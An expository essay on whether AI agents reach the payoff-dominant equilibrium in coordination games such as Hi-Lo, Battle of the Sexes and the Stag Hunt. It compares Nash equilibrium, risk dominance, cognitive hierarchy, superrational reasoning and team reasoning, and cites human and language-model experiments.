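# Whether AI agents reach the best equilibrium in coordination games, and what Nash equilibrium and team reasoning predict

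## Coordination games and what it means to reach the best equilibrium

In a coordination game, each participant does best by making a choice that fits the others' choices. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road must both swerve left or both swerve right, and it hardly matters which. Other games have several stable combinations of choices, one of which is better for everybody. AI agents, meaning programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, now face such games, sometimes with copies of themselves and sometimes with strangers. The questions are whether they reach the better outcome and which theory of rational choice would have predicted it. The two main candidates are Nash equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for them given the others' choices, and team reasoning, in which each player asks what the group should do and then does their part.

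A game has players, each with a list of actions. Every combination of actions gives each player a payoff, a number for how good that outcome is for them. A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which everyone is making a best reply, so no player gains by changing their own choice alone. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, John Nash (1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium. His proof requires that players can randomise, picking actions with fixed probabilities, and an equilibrium in which they do so is called a mixed equilibrium. Each of the three games below has three equilibria, and the definition does not rank them.

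In each cell of the tables, the first number is the payoff to the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who picks the column. The two players choose at the same time and cannot talk to each other.

### Hi-Lo

| | Hi | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Hi** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Lo** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, use this matrix and give a football example. One player can pass left or right, and a teammate can run left or right to meet the ball. They are more likely to score if both choose left than if both choose right, and they cannot score if they choose different sides.

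A cell is an equilibrium if neither player gains by switching alone. A player who does so drops from 2 to 0 if both chose Hi, and from 1 to 0 if both chose Lo, so (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo) are both equilibria, even though both players prefer (Hi, Hi). In the mismatched cells, either player gains by switching, so those cells are not equilibria.

The remaining equilibrium is mixed. Suppose the partner plays Hi with probability *p*. Then Hi earns 2*p* on average and Lo earns 1 − *p*. A player will randomise only if these are equal, so *p* = 1/3. Each player picks Hi only one time in three, even though Hi has the higher payoff, because each player's probabilities have to make the *partner* indifferent. The pair meets on Hi 1/9 of the time, meets on Lo 4/9 of the time and misses otherwise, so each player gets 2/9 + 4/9 = 2/3 on average. That is less than the 1 each would get from settling on Lo.

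Virtually all people choose Hi rather than mixing, as Gold and Colman (2018) note in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. Learning programs do not stay at the mixed equilibrium either, and *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) leaves mixed equilibria out of its analysis as "extremely unstable". The mixed equilibrium is unstable because Hi is strictly better once a partner's probability of choosing it rises above 1/3, and each player's adjustment then pushes the other further toward Hi.

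The mixed equilibrium still matters as a baseline. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores pairs of language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, against the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same rule. In the Hi-Lo game above, that would be the mixed equilibrium, where each player earns 2/3 on average. A pair that always plays Lo earns 1 each and so "beats Nash", although (Lo, Lo) is itself a Nash equilibrium and is worse for both players than (Hi, Hi).

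### Battle of the Sexes

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

The name comes from a story about a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart but disagree about where to go. The row player prefers A, and the column player prefers B. The payoffs here and in the Stag Hunt below are those Affonso (2026) gave language models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

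Both matches are equilibria, since a player who switches alone gets 0. For the mixed equilibrium, let the row player pick A with probability *p*. The column player then earns 7*p* from A and 10(1 − *p*) from B, and these are equal when *p* = 10/17, or about 59%. By the same reasoning, the column player picks B with probability 10/17. They match on A with probability 10/17 × 7/17 and on B with the same probability, so they match 48.4% of the time (140/289). Each player gets 7 × 10/17, or about 4.12, on average.

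This is a poor result, since accepting the partner's favourite every time would earn a player 7. Even two players who toss fair coins do slightly better, matching half the time for an average of 4.25. But coin-tossing is not an equilibrium, because against a coin-tosser a player earns 5 by choosing their own favourite and 3.5 by choosing the other option. If both players reason this way, each chooses their own favourite and they never match.

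Unlike Hi-Lo, this game has no equilibrium that is best for both players. The row player prefers (A, A), the column player prefers (B, B), and both outcomes pay 17 points in total. We can therefore measure whether agents match and how they share the gain, but not whether they reach the best equilibrium. When they match in a single round, one player gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Over many rounds, they can take turns getting the larger payoff, which is called alternation and pays each player an average of 8.5 points a round.

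### Stag Hunt

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt goes back to Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a hare alone. (Stag, Stag) is an equilibrium because a hunter who switches to Hare lowers their payoff from 4 to 3. (Hare, Hare) is also an equilibrium because a hunter who tries for the stag alone gets 0 instead of 2.

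The Stag Hunt differs from Hi-Lo in what players earn when their choices don't match. If the partner chooses Stag with probability *q*, Stag earns 4*q* on average and Hare earns 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Stag is therefore the better choice only if *q* is above 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses Stag with probability exactly 2/3, so both options earn 8/3, or about 2.67. Players earn more in this equilibrium than at (Hare, Hare), whereas in Hi-Lo they earn less in the mixed equilibrium than at (Lo, Lo).

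The threshold depends on the payoffs, so a result from a Stag Hunt means little without them. In the version Gold and Colman discuss, which they take from the game theorist Robert Aumann, two Stag-hunters get 9 each and two Hare-hunters get 7 each. If the players choose differently, the Hare-hunter gets 8 and the Stag-hunter gets nothing. The same calculation puts the threshold for this version at 7/8.

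### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced two properties of equilibria that recur throughout the literature. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. (Hi, Hi) is payoff-dominant because it gives each player 2, while the game's other two equilibria give 1 and 2/3. (Stag, Stag) is also payoff-dominant because it gives each player 4, while the other two equilibria in that game give 2.67 and 2. When people speak loosely of "the best equilibrium", they mean the payoff-dominant one.

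The *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the safer one. In a symmetric game with two actions, it is the equilibrium whose action is the better reply to a partner who picks each action with probability one half. In Hi-Lo, Hi earns 1 against such a partner and Lo earns 1/2, so the same equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. In the Stag Hunt above, Stag earns 2 and Hare earns 2.5, so joint Hare is risk-dominant even though joint Stag is payoff-dominant.

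Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, measure the size of the basin of attraction of Stag, which gives more information than a yes-or-no label. It is the highest probability of the partner choosing Hare at which Stag is still worth choosing. For the matrix above it is 1/3, or one minus the 2/3 threshold, and Stag is risk-dominant when the basin exceeds one half. They pooled eight earlier experiments, with 970 human subjects and 18 treatments. People did not reliably choose either the better-paying action or the safer one. Among treatments with basins between 0.1 and 0.5, the share choosing Stag in the eighth round ranged from none to 90%. The size of the basin did help explain behaviour, with more people choosing Stag when it was larger. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of payoff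 dominance and risk dominance and found that each affects people's choices independently.

Nash seems to have come across the same thing in 1951. One of his examples is a game of the Battle of the Sexes type in which one kind of mismatch is worse for the players than the other. He listed its three equilibria and remarked only that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" one of them. Each player's action in that equilibrium does better than the alternative against an opponent who chooses by coin toss.

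Choosing Hi therefore doesn't reveal whether an AI agent is drawn to the higher payoff or playing safe, since both lead to the same choice. Choosing Stag in the matrix above is more informative, because an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to choose either option would choose Hare. But the agent's reason is still uncertain, because Stag is an ordinary best reply for an agent that is at least two-thirds sure its partner will choose Stag. An agent paired with a copy of itself may have good grounds to be that sure.

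### What "converge" can mean

Researchers say that agents "converge" on an equilibrium in at least three quite different situations.

One is a learning process that settles down. In reinforcement learning, a program plays a game many times and shifts its action probabilities towards whatever earned more, until they stop changing. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that when an agent trains by playing against itself, the process finds a Nash equilibrium if it converges at all, but that equilibrium may be inefficient. Which equilibrium is reached can depend on details of the learner, such as its attitude to risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) analyses a game much like the Stag Hunt, where one action yields 4 or 0 and the other yields 2 or 3, depending on what the other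 player does. Large populations of learners end up at the higher-payoff equilibrium if they are risk-seeking enough and at the safer one if they are risk-averse enough.

Agents whose independent one-shot choices happen to agree have not settled into an equilibrium over time, because they never adjust their choices. Sinishaw and colleagues gave separate copies of a language model the same game and told each copy only that its counterpart was running the same model. Each copy answered once, with no messages and no history. Two copies that always pick the first option listed will match every time without considering each other, so the researchers rotated the labels of the actions. A match also doesn't show that the agents would keep their choices if they could see the result and choose again.

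Repeated play can also settle into a stable pattern. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had language models play the same partner for ten rounds, adding the results so far to the prompt each time. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so any adjustment came from reading the history. A stable pattern can span more than one cell of the payoff table, as when players in Battle of the Sexes alternate between (A, A) and (B, B). GPT-4, the largest model they tested, could not coordinate with a partner that alternated. *FAIRGAME* (2025) uses a looser measure, how often models' choices match from one round to the next, and found that GPT-4o went from mostly mismatching in the first round of Battle of the Sexes to moderate coordination by the end. Such an increase shows that the models are matching more often, but not which one is getting the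 payoff of 10.

### Self-play and cross-play

Whether agents coordinate well depends on the partner as well as the game. In self-play, an agent plays with a copy of itself or with the agent it trained alongside, while in cross-play it plays with a different model or an agent from a separate training run. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) illustrates the difference with robots that learn to avoid each other in self-play. Each training run settles at random on swerving left or swerving right, so robots always avoid their training partners, but robots from different runs crash half the time.

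Hu and colleagues describe a game in which two players each pull one of ten identical levers and get 1 point each if they pull the same one. Agents that train together can settle on any lever and always score, but strangers can only guess, and average 0.1. If the payoff for one lever is lowered to 0.9, strangers who guess among the other nine average 0.11, while strangers who both pull the 0.9 lever get 0.9. So when several equilibria tie for best, aiming for the highest payoff can be a mistake with an unfamiliar partner. This problem doesn't arise in Hi-Lo, where only one equilibrium has the highest payoff.

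Researchers usually measure this by training the same program several times from different random starting points and pairing every run with every other. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the self-play score as the average over runs paired with themselves, the cross-play score as the average over runs paired with different runs, and the gap as the difference. A large gap means that the agents rely on arbitrary habits from training. Wolski and colleagues also tested whether reruns of a single program are too alike to stand in for agents from different developers. They varied the programming details across 11 versions of one training method and found almost no difference, with an average score of 4.89 within a version and 4.85 across versions, though they tested only one game.

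A pair of language models can be two copies of one model or two different models. Affonso ran 16 models in every pairing, including each with itself, but nine of the stronger models faced only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, so his data cannot show how those nine would fare with one another.

Cross-play is a harder test than self-play, but agents can pass it without reaching the best equilibrium. *ConventionPlay* (2026) observes that some conventions yield far higher joint returns than others. Suppose ten training runs play the Hi-Lo game above, and five settle on Hi and five on Lo. The average self-play score is 1.5 and the average cross-play score is 0.67, and the gap of 0.83 shows that the runs settled on different conventions. If all ten settle on Lo, both scores are 1 and the gap is zero, although every pair earns half of what it could.

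## What Nash equilibrium predicts, and what must be added to single out one outcome

Almost everyone who sees the Hi-Lo game chooses Hi, but it is surprisingly hard to prove that they should. In *The Hi-Lo Paradox*, Bacharach (2006) finds it ironic that game theory, though central to the study of coordination, has no simple explanation for some of the simplest forms of coordination.

### Why "play Hi" does not follow

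A proof would have to start from what standard game theory assumes about the two players, here Ann and Bob.

1. Ann and Bob are rational: each picks the action with the highest expected payoff, given what they believe the other will do.
2. Their rationality and the payoffs are common knowledge. Both know these things, both know that both know them, and so on without end.
3. Hi is the best choice for either player only if the other is likely enough to play Hi (at least one chance in three, with the payoffs above).
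4. Lo is the best choice for either player only if the other is likely enough to play Lo (at least two chances in three).

The statements about Hi and Lo can be checked by arithmetic. Common knowledge of rationality is a substantial assumption, which *Common reasoning in games* describes as fundamental to the standard theory.

Ann should play Hi if Bob will. Bob will play Hi if he expects Ann to, and he will expect that if he thinks she expects him to play Hi. However far Ann follows this chain, each reason she finds rests on another expectation. The same reasoning supports Lo. If Ann and Bob each expect the other to play Lo, they both play it and get 1 each instead of 2, even though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

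These assumptions don't even guarantee that the players match. Game theorists call an action *rationalizable* if it survives a process of repeated elimination. Every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the partner is removed, and the same test is applied to the remaining actions until no more can be removed. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) shows that when a theory may recommend several actions, common knowledge of rationality rules out only the actions this process removes. In Hi-Lo, Battle of the Sexes and the Stag Hunt, it removes none, because every action is a best reply to some belief. In Hi-Lo, Ann may play Hi because she expects Bob to play Hi, while Bob plays Lo because he expects Ann to play Lo. They both get 0, even though each acted rationally given a mistaken belief about the other.

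Nash equilibrium excludes this case by requiring that expectations be correct. Nash's own justification, which van Damme sets out, assumes that the game has one rational prediction and that the players know it. Each player's predicted strategy must then be a best reply to the others', since otherwise a player who knew the prediction would deviate from it. This argument is sound, but it implies only that if Hi-Lo has a single rational prediction, that prediction is an equilibrium. Hi-Lo has three equilibria, so the argument is not enough to single out one of them.

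### "But Hi is obviously rational"

This is the usual reply, and it may well be right. But it can mean several things, and each changes a different part of the argument.

(Hi, Hi) is best for both players, but Ann controls only her own choice. Choosing Hi gives her 2 if Bob also chooses Hi and 0 otherwise. If she chooses Hi because it is her part of the best pair, she is reasoning as a member of a team and has given up the premise that each player picks their own best action given what they expect the other to do.

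Caring about the partner does not have the same effect. Colman and colleagues imagine a player who gives 60% weight to her own payoff and 40% to her partner's. She values (Hi, Hi) at 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2, which is still 2. The other cells don't change either, because the two players always receive the same amount.

Ann can't justify playing Hi by saying that she knows nothing about Bob and treating his two actions as equally likely. That would favor Hi, but it drops the premise that Bob is rational and that Ann knows it. If the argument were valid, Bob could follow it too and would play Hi for certain, so Ann's fifty-fifty estimate would be wrong. Colman and colleagues raise the same objection to a belief that Bob will play Hi with probability 0.75, or any other probability short of certainty. Ann can be certain that Bob will play Hi without contradicting herself, but the same is true of Lo,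 so the original puzzle remains.

Finally, the reply may mean that people do play Hi, so Ann should expect it. This is a good reason, and it adds evidence about partners without changing any of the premises. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* recounts Kadane and Larkey's view that no norm of Bayesian rationality determines what probabilities players should assign to one another's choices, and that they should use whatever information they have. But the recommendation then depends on the population, and the same reasoning would favour Lo among players who habitually chose Lo.

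*Initiating Coordination* argues that individual rationality does produce coordination in Hi-Lo, at least for ideal agents in ideal circumstances. But the paper agrees that maximising expected payoff supports neither equilibrium, even with common knowledge, so its solution relies on further principles of strategic rationality. The disagreement over whether individual rationality is enough is partly about which principles count as individual.

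### Payoff dominance as an added principle

The most direct remedy is to include a rule for selecting one equilibrium in the definition of rationality. Harsanyi and Selten did this in their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. They wanted a theory that would select exactly one equilibrium in every game from the game's mathematical structure alone. Their procedure compares equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance, and payoff dominance takes priority when the two conflict.

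This gives Hi in Hi-Lo and Stag in the Stag Hunt. In Battle of the Sexes, neither match is better for both players. A theory based only on the game's structure has to treat the players alike, so, as van Damme explains, it must select the mixed equilibrium, which leaves both Ann and Bob worse off than either match would.

In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) object that the arguments for treating payoff dominance as part of rationality come close to simply assuming collective rationality. They also doubt that payoff dominance always fits intuition. In their example, a bet wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. You both do best if you both accept, but you would need to be more than 90% sure that the stranger will accept before taking the bet. They believe many people would hesitate even if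 the two could talk beforehand.

Aumann had a more specific objection about talk. Suppose Ann tells Bob that she will choose Stag. If she means it, she wants him to choose Stag too, because she then gets 4 rather than 0. If she secretly plans to choose Hare, she still wants him to choose Stag, because she then gets 3 rather than 2. She would make the same promise either way, so Bob learns nothing from it. Harsanyi and Selten conceded that we cannot expect players to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium unless payoff dominance is "part of the rationality concept they are using" from the start.

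Harsanyi had abandoned the payoff-dominance principle by 1995, persuaded by Aumann's argument, according to Gold and Colman. His *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, and from this estimates a theoretical probability for every equilibrium. The theory selects the most probable equilibrium as the solution and gives risk dominance precedence over payoff dominance.

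Aumann's objection does not apply to Hi-Lo, though. If Ann planned to play Lo, she would want Bob to play Lo too and would have no reason to announce Hi, so Bob can learn something about her plan from the announcement. The case against payoff dominance applies to games like the Stag Hunt, in which a player can profit from a partner's misplaced trust.

### Risk dominance and global games

For games with two players and two actions, Harsanyi and Selten choose between equilibria by risk dominance. They multiply the two players' losses from switching alone and select the equilibrium with the larger product. In Hi-Lo, the product is 2 × 2 = 4 for (Hi, Hi) and 1 × 1 = 1 for (Lo, Lo), so the prediction is Hi. In the Stag Hunt, it is 1 × 1 = 1 for joint Stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for joint Hare, so the prediction is Hare. In Battle of the Sexes, the product is 70 for both matching outcomes, so risk dominance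 doesn't choose between them.

The main argument that rational players should care about this product comes from *global games*, in which players are slightly unsure what the payoffs are. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved that in two-by-two games, as the uncertainty shrinks to nothing, repeatedly eliminating inferior strategies leaves only the risk-dominant choice.

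van Damme works through the proof for the same Stag Hunt. Joint Stag pays 4, and a lone stag-hunter gets 0, as before. Let two hare-hunters get *x* each, and let a lone hare-hunter get *x* + 1. The game in the table above has *x* = 2. Before play, *x* could be anything from −1 to 4 with equal likelihood, and each player then gets a reading of it with a small independent error.

When *x* is above 3, Hare is better whatever the partner does, so a player with a reading clearly above 3 hunts hare. A player whose reading is about 3 is at the edge of that region. The partner's reading is as likely to be higher as lower, so the partner will hunt hare with a probability of at least one half. Stag then earns at most 2. Hare earns about 3.5 against a partner who is equally likely to do either, so this player hunts hare too. That extends the region in which everyone hunts hare, so a player with a slightly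 lower reading is now at its edge and hunts hare for the same reason. The region spreads downward until a player at the edge is indifferent, which happens when 4 × ½ = *x* + ½, or *x* = 1.5. Below 0, Stag is better whatever the partner does, and the same reasoning extends the Stag region upward until it meets the Hare region at 1.5. A player who reads *x* = 2 therefore hunts hare.

Both players in that case know the payoffs almost exactly, and both know that joint Stag yields a higher payoff. They lack only common knowledge of this. Each can imagine a partner who imagines a partner, and so on, until one of these imagined partners thinks hares are so plentiful that nobody would hunt the stag.

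The argument's conclusion depends on the kind of uncertainty. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each have a small, independent chance of running into a hare. If that chance is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone hunts the stag unless a hare turns up. In most experiments with language models, both players read the same exact payoffs, so they have little reason for either kind of doubt.

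In two-by-two games, the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the one selected by global games, but in larger groups the two can differ. Suppose three hunters get 1 each if all of them choose Stag. A hunter who chooses Stag gets 0 if anyone chooses Hare, and a hunter who chooses Hare always gets 0.35. Harsanyi and Selten's general definition of risk dominance selects Stag because (1 − 0.35)² is about 0.42, which is more than 0.35. The global-games argument selects Hare because 0.35 is more than 1/3.

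Models of learning and evolution also support risk dominance. Van Damme notes that when players occasionally experiment, the risk-dominant equilibrium may be the only one to survive in the long run, because it has the larger basin of attraction and is harder to dislodge. This justification doesn't require players to reason elaborately, so it may suit simple learning programs better than global games do.

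### Cognitive hierarchy

Another approach drops the assumption that rationality is common knowledge. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) assumes that players reason for different numbers of steps. Step-0 players choose each action with equal probability. Step-1 players best-respond to step-0 players, step-2 players best-respond to a mixture of step-0 and step-1 players, and so on. Everyone believes that all other players reason for fewer steps than they do. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution across players, and an average of 1.5 steps fits human choices in many games.

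A step-1 player expects the partner to pick each action with probability one half. Risk dominance is tested under the same assumption, so the player chooses the risk-dominant action, which is Hi in Hi-Lo and Hare in the Stag Hunt. Camerer and colleagues prove that once players at one step choose a pure equilibrium strategy (one without randomising), players at all higher steps choose it too, so everyone above step 0 makes these choices. With an average of 1.5 steps, 22% of players are at step 0. Half of them also choose Hi or Hare, so the predicted share is 89% for Hi in Hi-Lo and for Hare in the Stag Hunt.

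In Battle of the Sexes, a step-1 player insists on their own favourite, which is the best reply to a step-0 partner, who tosses a coin. A step-2 player thinks 40% of partners are at step 0 and 60% at step 1, and so expects a partner to insist four times in five. Giving in then earns 5.6 on average and insisting earns 2, so the step-2 player gives in. Step-3 players insist again, and step-4 players give in. About 59% of the whole population insists, almost exactly as in the mixed equilibrium, so randomly paired players match about as often as they would there. But two players at the same step above 0 never match, because they both insist or both give in. This applies to copies of one AI model if they reason to the same depth.

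Gold and Colman object that the model is not a theory of rational play by the usual standard, because it treats step-0 partners as random devices and players' beliefs about the population are often false. This matters less for predicting behaviour, where a bigger problem is that the result in the Stag Hunt depends on what step-0 players do. The model assumes they choose uniformly at random, which Camerer and colleagues call a placeholder. If step-0 players were instead attracted by the payoff of 4 and chose Stag more than two-thirds of the time, all higher-step players would choose Stag too. Cognitive hierarchy and team reasoning both predict Hi, so researchers have had to build other games to tell them apart.

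### Correlated equilibrium

In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal recommending an action, and no player gains by ignoring it if the other follows theirs. Traffic lights are a familiar example. Ann and Bob could play Battle of the Sexes by flipping a coin they both see, choosing A on heads and B on tails. On heads, Bob would rather they both chose B, but Ann is choosing A, so he gets 7 by following the coin and 0 by ignoring it. They always match, and each averages 8.5, the same as if they alternated.

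Correlated equilibrium does not solve the Hi-Lo puzzle. A signal that always directs both players to Hi gives a correlated equilibrium, but so does one that always directs them to Lo, and the same holds for Stag and Hare. Van Damme classifies correlated equilibrium as a coarsening of Nash equilibrium, so it admits more outcomes.

It also needs a signal that both players can see and interpret in the same way. If Ann takes heads to mean A and Bob takes it to mean B, the coin is useless. In repeated play, the round number can serve as the signal, so that the players alternate between A in odd rounds and B in even ones. In a single round without communication, the players may have no suitable signal, or only a slight one, such as the order in which the options appear.

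### Superrational reasoning

The last proposal concerns players who reason identically. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, compares reasoning to arithmetic. Two children in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Likewise, if reason dictates an answer in a game that looks the same to both players, both will arrive at it. They then only need to work out which shared answer is better. In Fourny's (2017) description, a superrational player considers only the diagonal of the payoff table, where both players make the same choice.

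Identical reasoners always make the same choice, so they only need to compare the payoffs on the diagonal. In Hi-Lo these payoffs are 2 and 1, so both players choose Hi. In the Stag Hunt the payoffs are 4 and 2, so both choose Stag, with no risk of hunting alone. Stag can be the better choice even if the players aren't sure they reason identically. Suppose Ann believes that Bob reasons exactly as she does with probability *r* and otherwise picks at random. Her expected payoff is 2 + 2*r* from Stag and 2.5 − 0.5*r* from Hare, so Stag is better when *r* is above 0.2.

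Hofstadter devised the idea to apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. He put a version to twenty friends, hoping they would see the logic, but fourteen defected. According to Gold and Colman, most decision theorists side with the defectors, because a partner's resemblance to you does not let you cause their choice. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* makes the related point that people who argue from symmetry confuse a conclusion of the analysis with an assumption about behaviour. Ann may conclude that she and Bob will act alike, but it doesn't follow that he would have acted differently if she had.

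The objection has less force in Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt. Superrational players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have to pass up a gain, whereas a player who is confident that the partner will choose Hi or Stag wants to choose it too. The danger in these games is doubt about what the partner will do. Hofstadter describes a game, which he credits to the logician Bob Wolf, in which each of twenty people can press a button to get $100. If nobody presses, everybody gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. This is a twenty-person Stag Hunt. Holding back has a higher expected payoff than pressing only if each of the other nineteen is at least 89% likely to hold back, assuming they decide independently. Hofstadter would hold back, but Wolf would press the button. Hofstadter worries that a player who feels a flicker of doubt will realise that everyone else has felt it too,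 and that the cleverest players will panic first.

Battle of the Sexes defeats superrational reasoning for a different reason. If each player sees the game from their own side, the options are "my favourite" and "my partner's favourite", and the table looks like this:

| | Mine | My partner's |
|---|---|---|
| **Mine** | 0, 0 | 10, 7 |
| **My partner's** | 7, 10 | 0, 0 |

Both cells on the diagonal have payoffs of zero, because two copies that each pick "my favourite" go to different places, and so do two copies that each give way. Hofstadter tells a story about a similar trap. You want to attend one concert and hear about another from Jane because her taste is exactly like yours, but for the same reason she will be at the same concert as you.

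His remedy for such cases is to randomise. If both players insist with the same probability *p*, each earns 17*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at *p* = 1/2. Tossing fair coins therefore earns slightly more than the mixed equilibrium, though it is not itself an equilibrium. The copies need independent coins, since two copies that draw the same random number will clash every time. If the description of the game tells them which of them is the row player, they can avoid clashing and do much better by both following a rule such as "go to the row player's favourite".

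A choice of Hi is equally consistent with payoff dominance, risk dominance, cognitive hierarchy and superrational reasoning, but their predictions differ in the example Stag Hunt. Team reasoning has a separate row in the table below, but its entries depend on what counts as best for the pair and on whether each player expects the other to reason as a team.

| Account | Hi-Lo | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt |
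|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge of rationality alone | Any cell | Any cell | Any cell |
| Nash equilibrium | Both Hi, both Lo, or mixed | Both A, both B, or mixed | Both Stag, both Hare, or mixed |
| Payoff dominance, in Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory | Hi | Mixed equilibrium: 48% matches | Stag |
| Risk dominance | Hi | Tie between the two matches | Hare |
| Cognitive hierarchy with random step-0 players | Hi | About 48% matches overall; none between players at the same step above 0 | Hare |
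| Correlated equilibrium with a shared signal | Hi or Lo, as the signal directs | A or B, as the signal directs; 8.5 each on average with a fair coin | Stag or Hare, as the signal directs |
| Superrational reasoning, each player seeing only their own side | Hi | No matches without randomising; 50% with independent coins | Stag |
| Team reasoning | — | — | — |

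## What team reasoning predicts

Ann gets stuck in Hi-Lo because she asks "What should I do?", and the answer depends on what Bob does. In team reasoning, she asks "What should we do?" instead. The obvious answer is that they should both choose Hi, so she chooses Hi as her part of that plan.

### Where the idea came from

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, trace the idea to moral philosophy. David Hodgson (1967) was the first to use the Hi-Lo game, to argue that act utilitarianism and rule utilitarianism are different. An act utilitarian does whatever has the best consequences given what other people do. A rule utilitarian follows the rule that would have the best consequences if everyone followed it. If two act utilitarians each expect the other to choose Lo, both will choose Lo, and neither has made a mistake by their own standard. Two rule utilitarians will both choose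 Hi, because that is the best rule for everyone to follow.

Donald Regan (1980) proposed that people should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences they can, given what those who aren't cooperating do. His group was all of humanity, and its goal was the overall good. The economists Robert Sugden (1993, 2003) and Michael Bacharach (1999, 2006) turned the idea into a theory of games, in which the group can be as small as two players and have its own goals.

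### The reasoning, step by step

Gold and Sugden set out team reasoning as an argument with premises and a conclusion. Slightly simplified, Ann's version is:

1. Bob and I are the members of a group.
2. Each of us identifies with the group, meaning that we think of it as a single agent with a single goal.
3. Each of us wants the outcome that is best for the group.
4. One joint plan is better for the group than any other.
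5. So I should do my part in that plan.

The second, third and fourth premises must be common knowledge between Ann and Bob. Ann also needs a measure of what is best for the group, and the simplest is the average of the two payoffs. In Hi-Lo, the average is 2 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo and 0 otherwise, so Ann chooses Hi. In the example Stag Hunt, the average is 4 if both choose Stag, 2 if both choose Hare and 1.5 if they choose differently, so she chooses Stag.

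Under best-reply reasoning, Ann can conclude only that she should choose Hi if Bob will, and that condition starts the regress. If she reasons as a member of a team, she settles on the plan first. She can then use the plan to predict that Bob will choose Hi, because he can work through the same argument, but her conclusion doesn't depend on that prediction.

If the group has only one member, the schema becomes ordinary individual rationality: I want what is best for me, this action is best, so I should do it. Gold and Sugden treat standard theory as a special case of team reasoning. In both theories, who counts as the agent must be settled before any reasoning about means and ends. Gold and Colman add that standard theory already groups agents implicitly, since it treats a person's successive momentary selves as one player.

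Team reasoning makes choosing Hi rational for players who identify with the group. It doesn't show that they ought to identify with the group, and Gold and Colman think this probably can't be proved.

### The objection that only the payoffs have changed

Many game theorists would say that team reasoning is unnecessary. Payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, so if Ann cares about the pair, her payoffs should reflect that, and we should analyse the new game in the usual way. Ken Binmore, whom Gold and Sugden take as the main spokesman for this view, dismissed the argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma as "a wrong analysis of the wrong game".

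The Stag Hunt shows what happens if we follow this advice. Suppose each hunter cares only about the average of the two payoffs:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Hare** | 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

With this change, Stag is the better choice if the partner's probability of choosing it is above 1/6, rather than 2/3, and joint Stag becomes risk-dominant. But joint Hare is still an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to Stag alone lowers the average from 2 to 1.5. Two hunters who care only about the pair will therefore both choose Hare if each is sure the other will.

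In Hi-Lo, both players choosing Lo remains an equilibrium even if they care about each other's payoffs or dislike inequality, since their payoffs are equal in every outcome. Gold and Sugden also consider players who return kindness for kindness. If both choose Lo, each is doing as much for the other as possible given the other's choice, so neither is being unkind and neither has a reason to switch. No payoff change of this kind removes the Lo equilibrium, so Gold and Sugden conclude that the theory has to change the agent as well as the payoffs.

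That seems right for Hi-Lo. In the Stag Hunt, the objection still has some force, because choosing Stag may not be evidence of team reasoning. An individual who cares about the average payoff, and who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose Stag or Hare, will choose Stag without any team reasoning.

### Framing and assurance

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how a player comes to identify with a group. Bacharach thinks it depends on framing, meaning the concepts a player happens to use when thinking about the game. He compares it to the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. A player may see a game as a problem "for me" or "for us", and she does not choose which.

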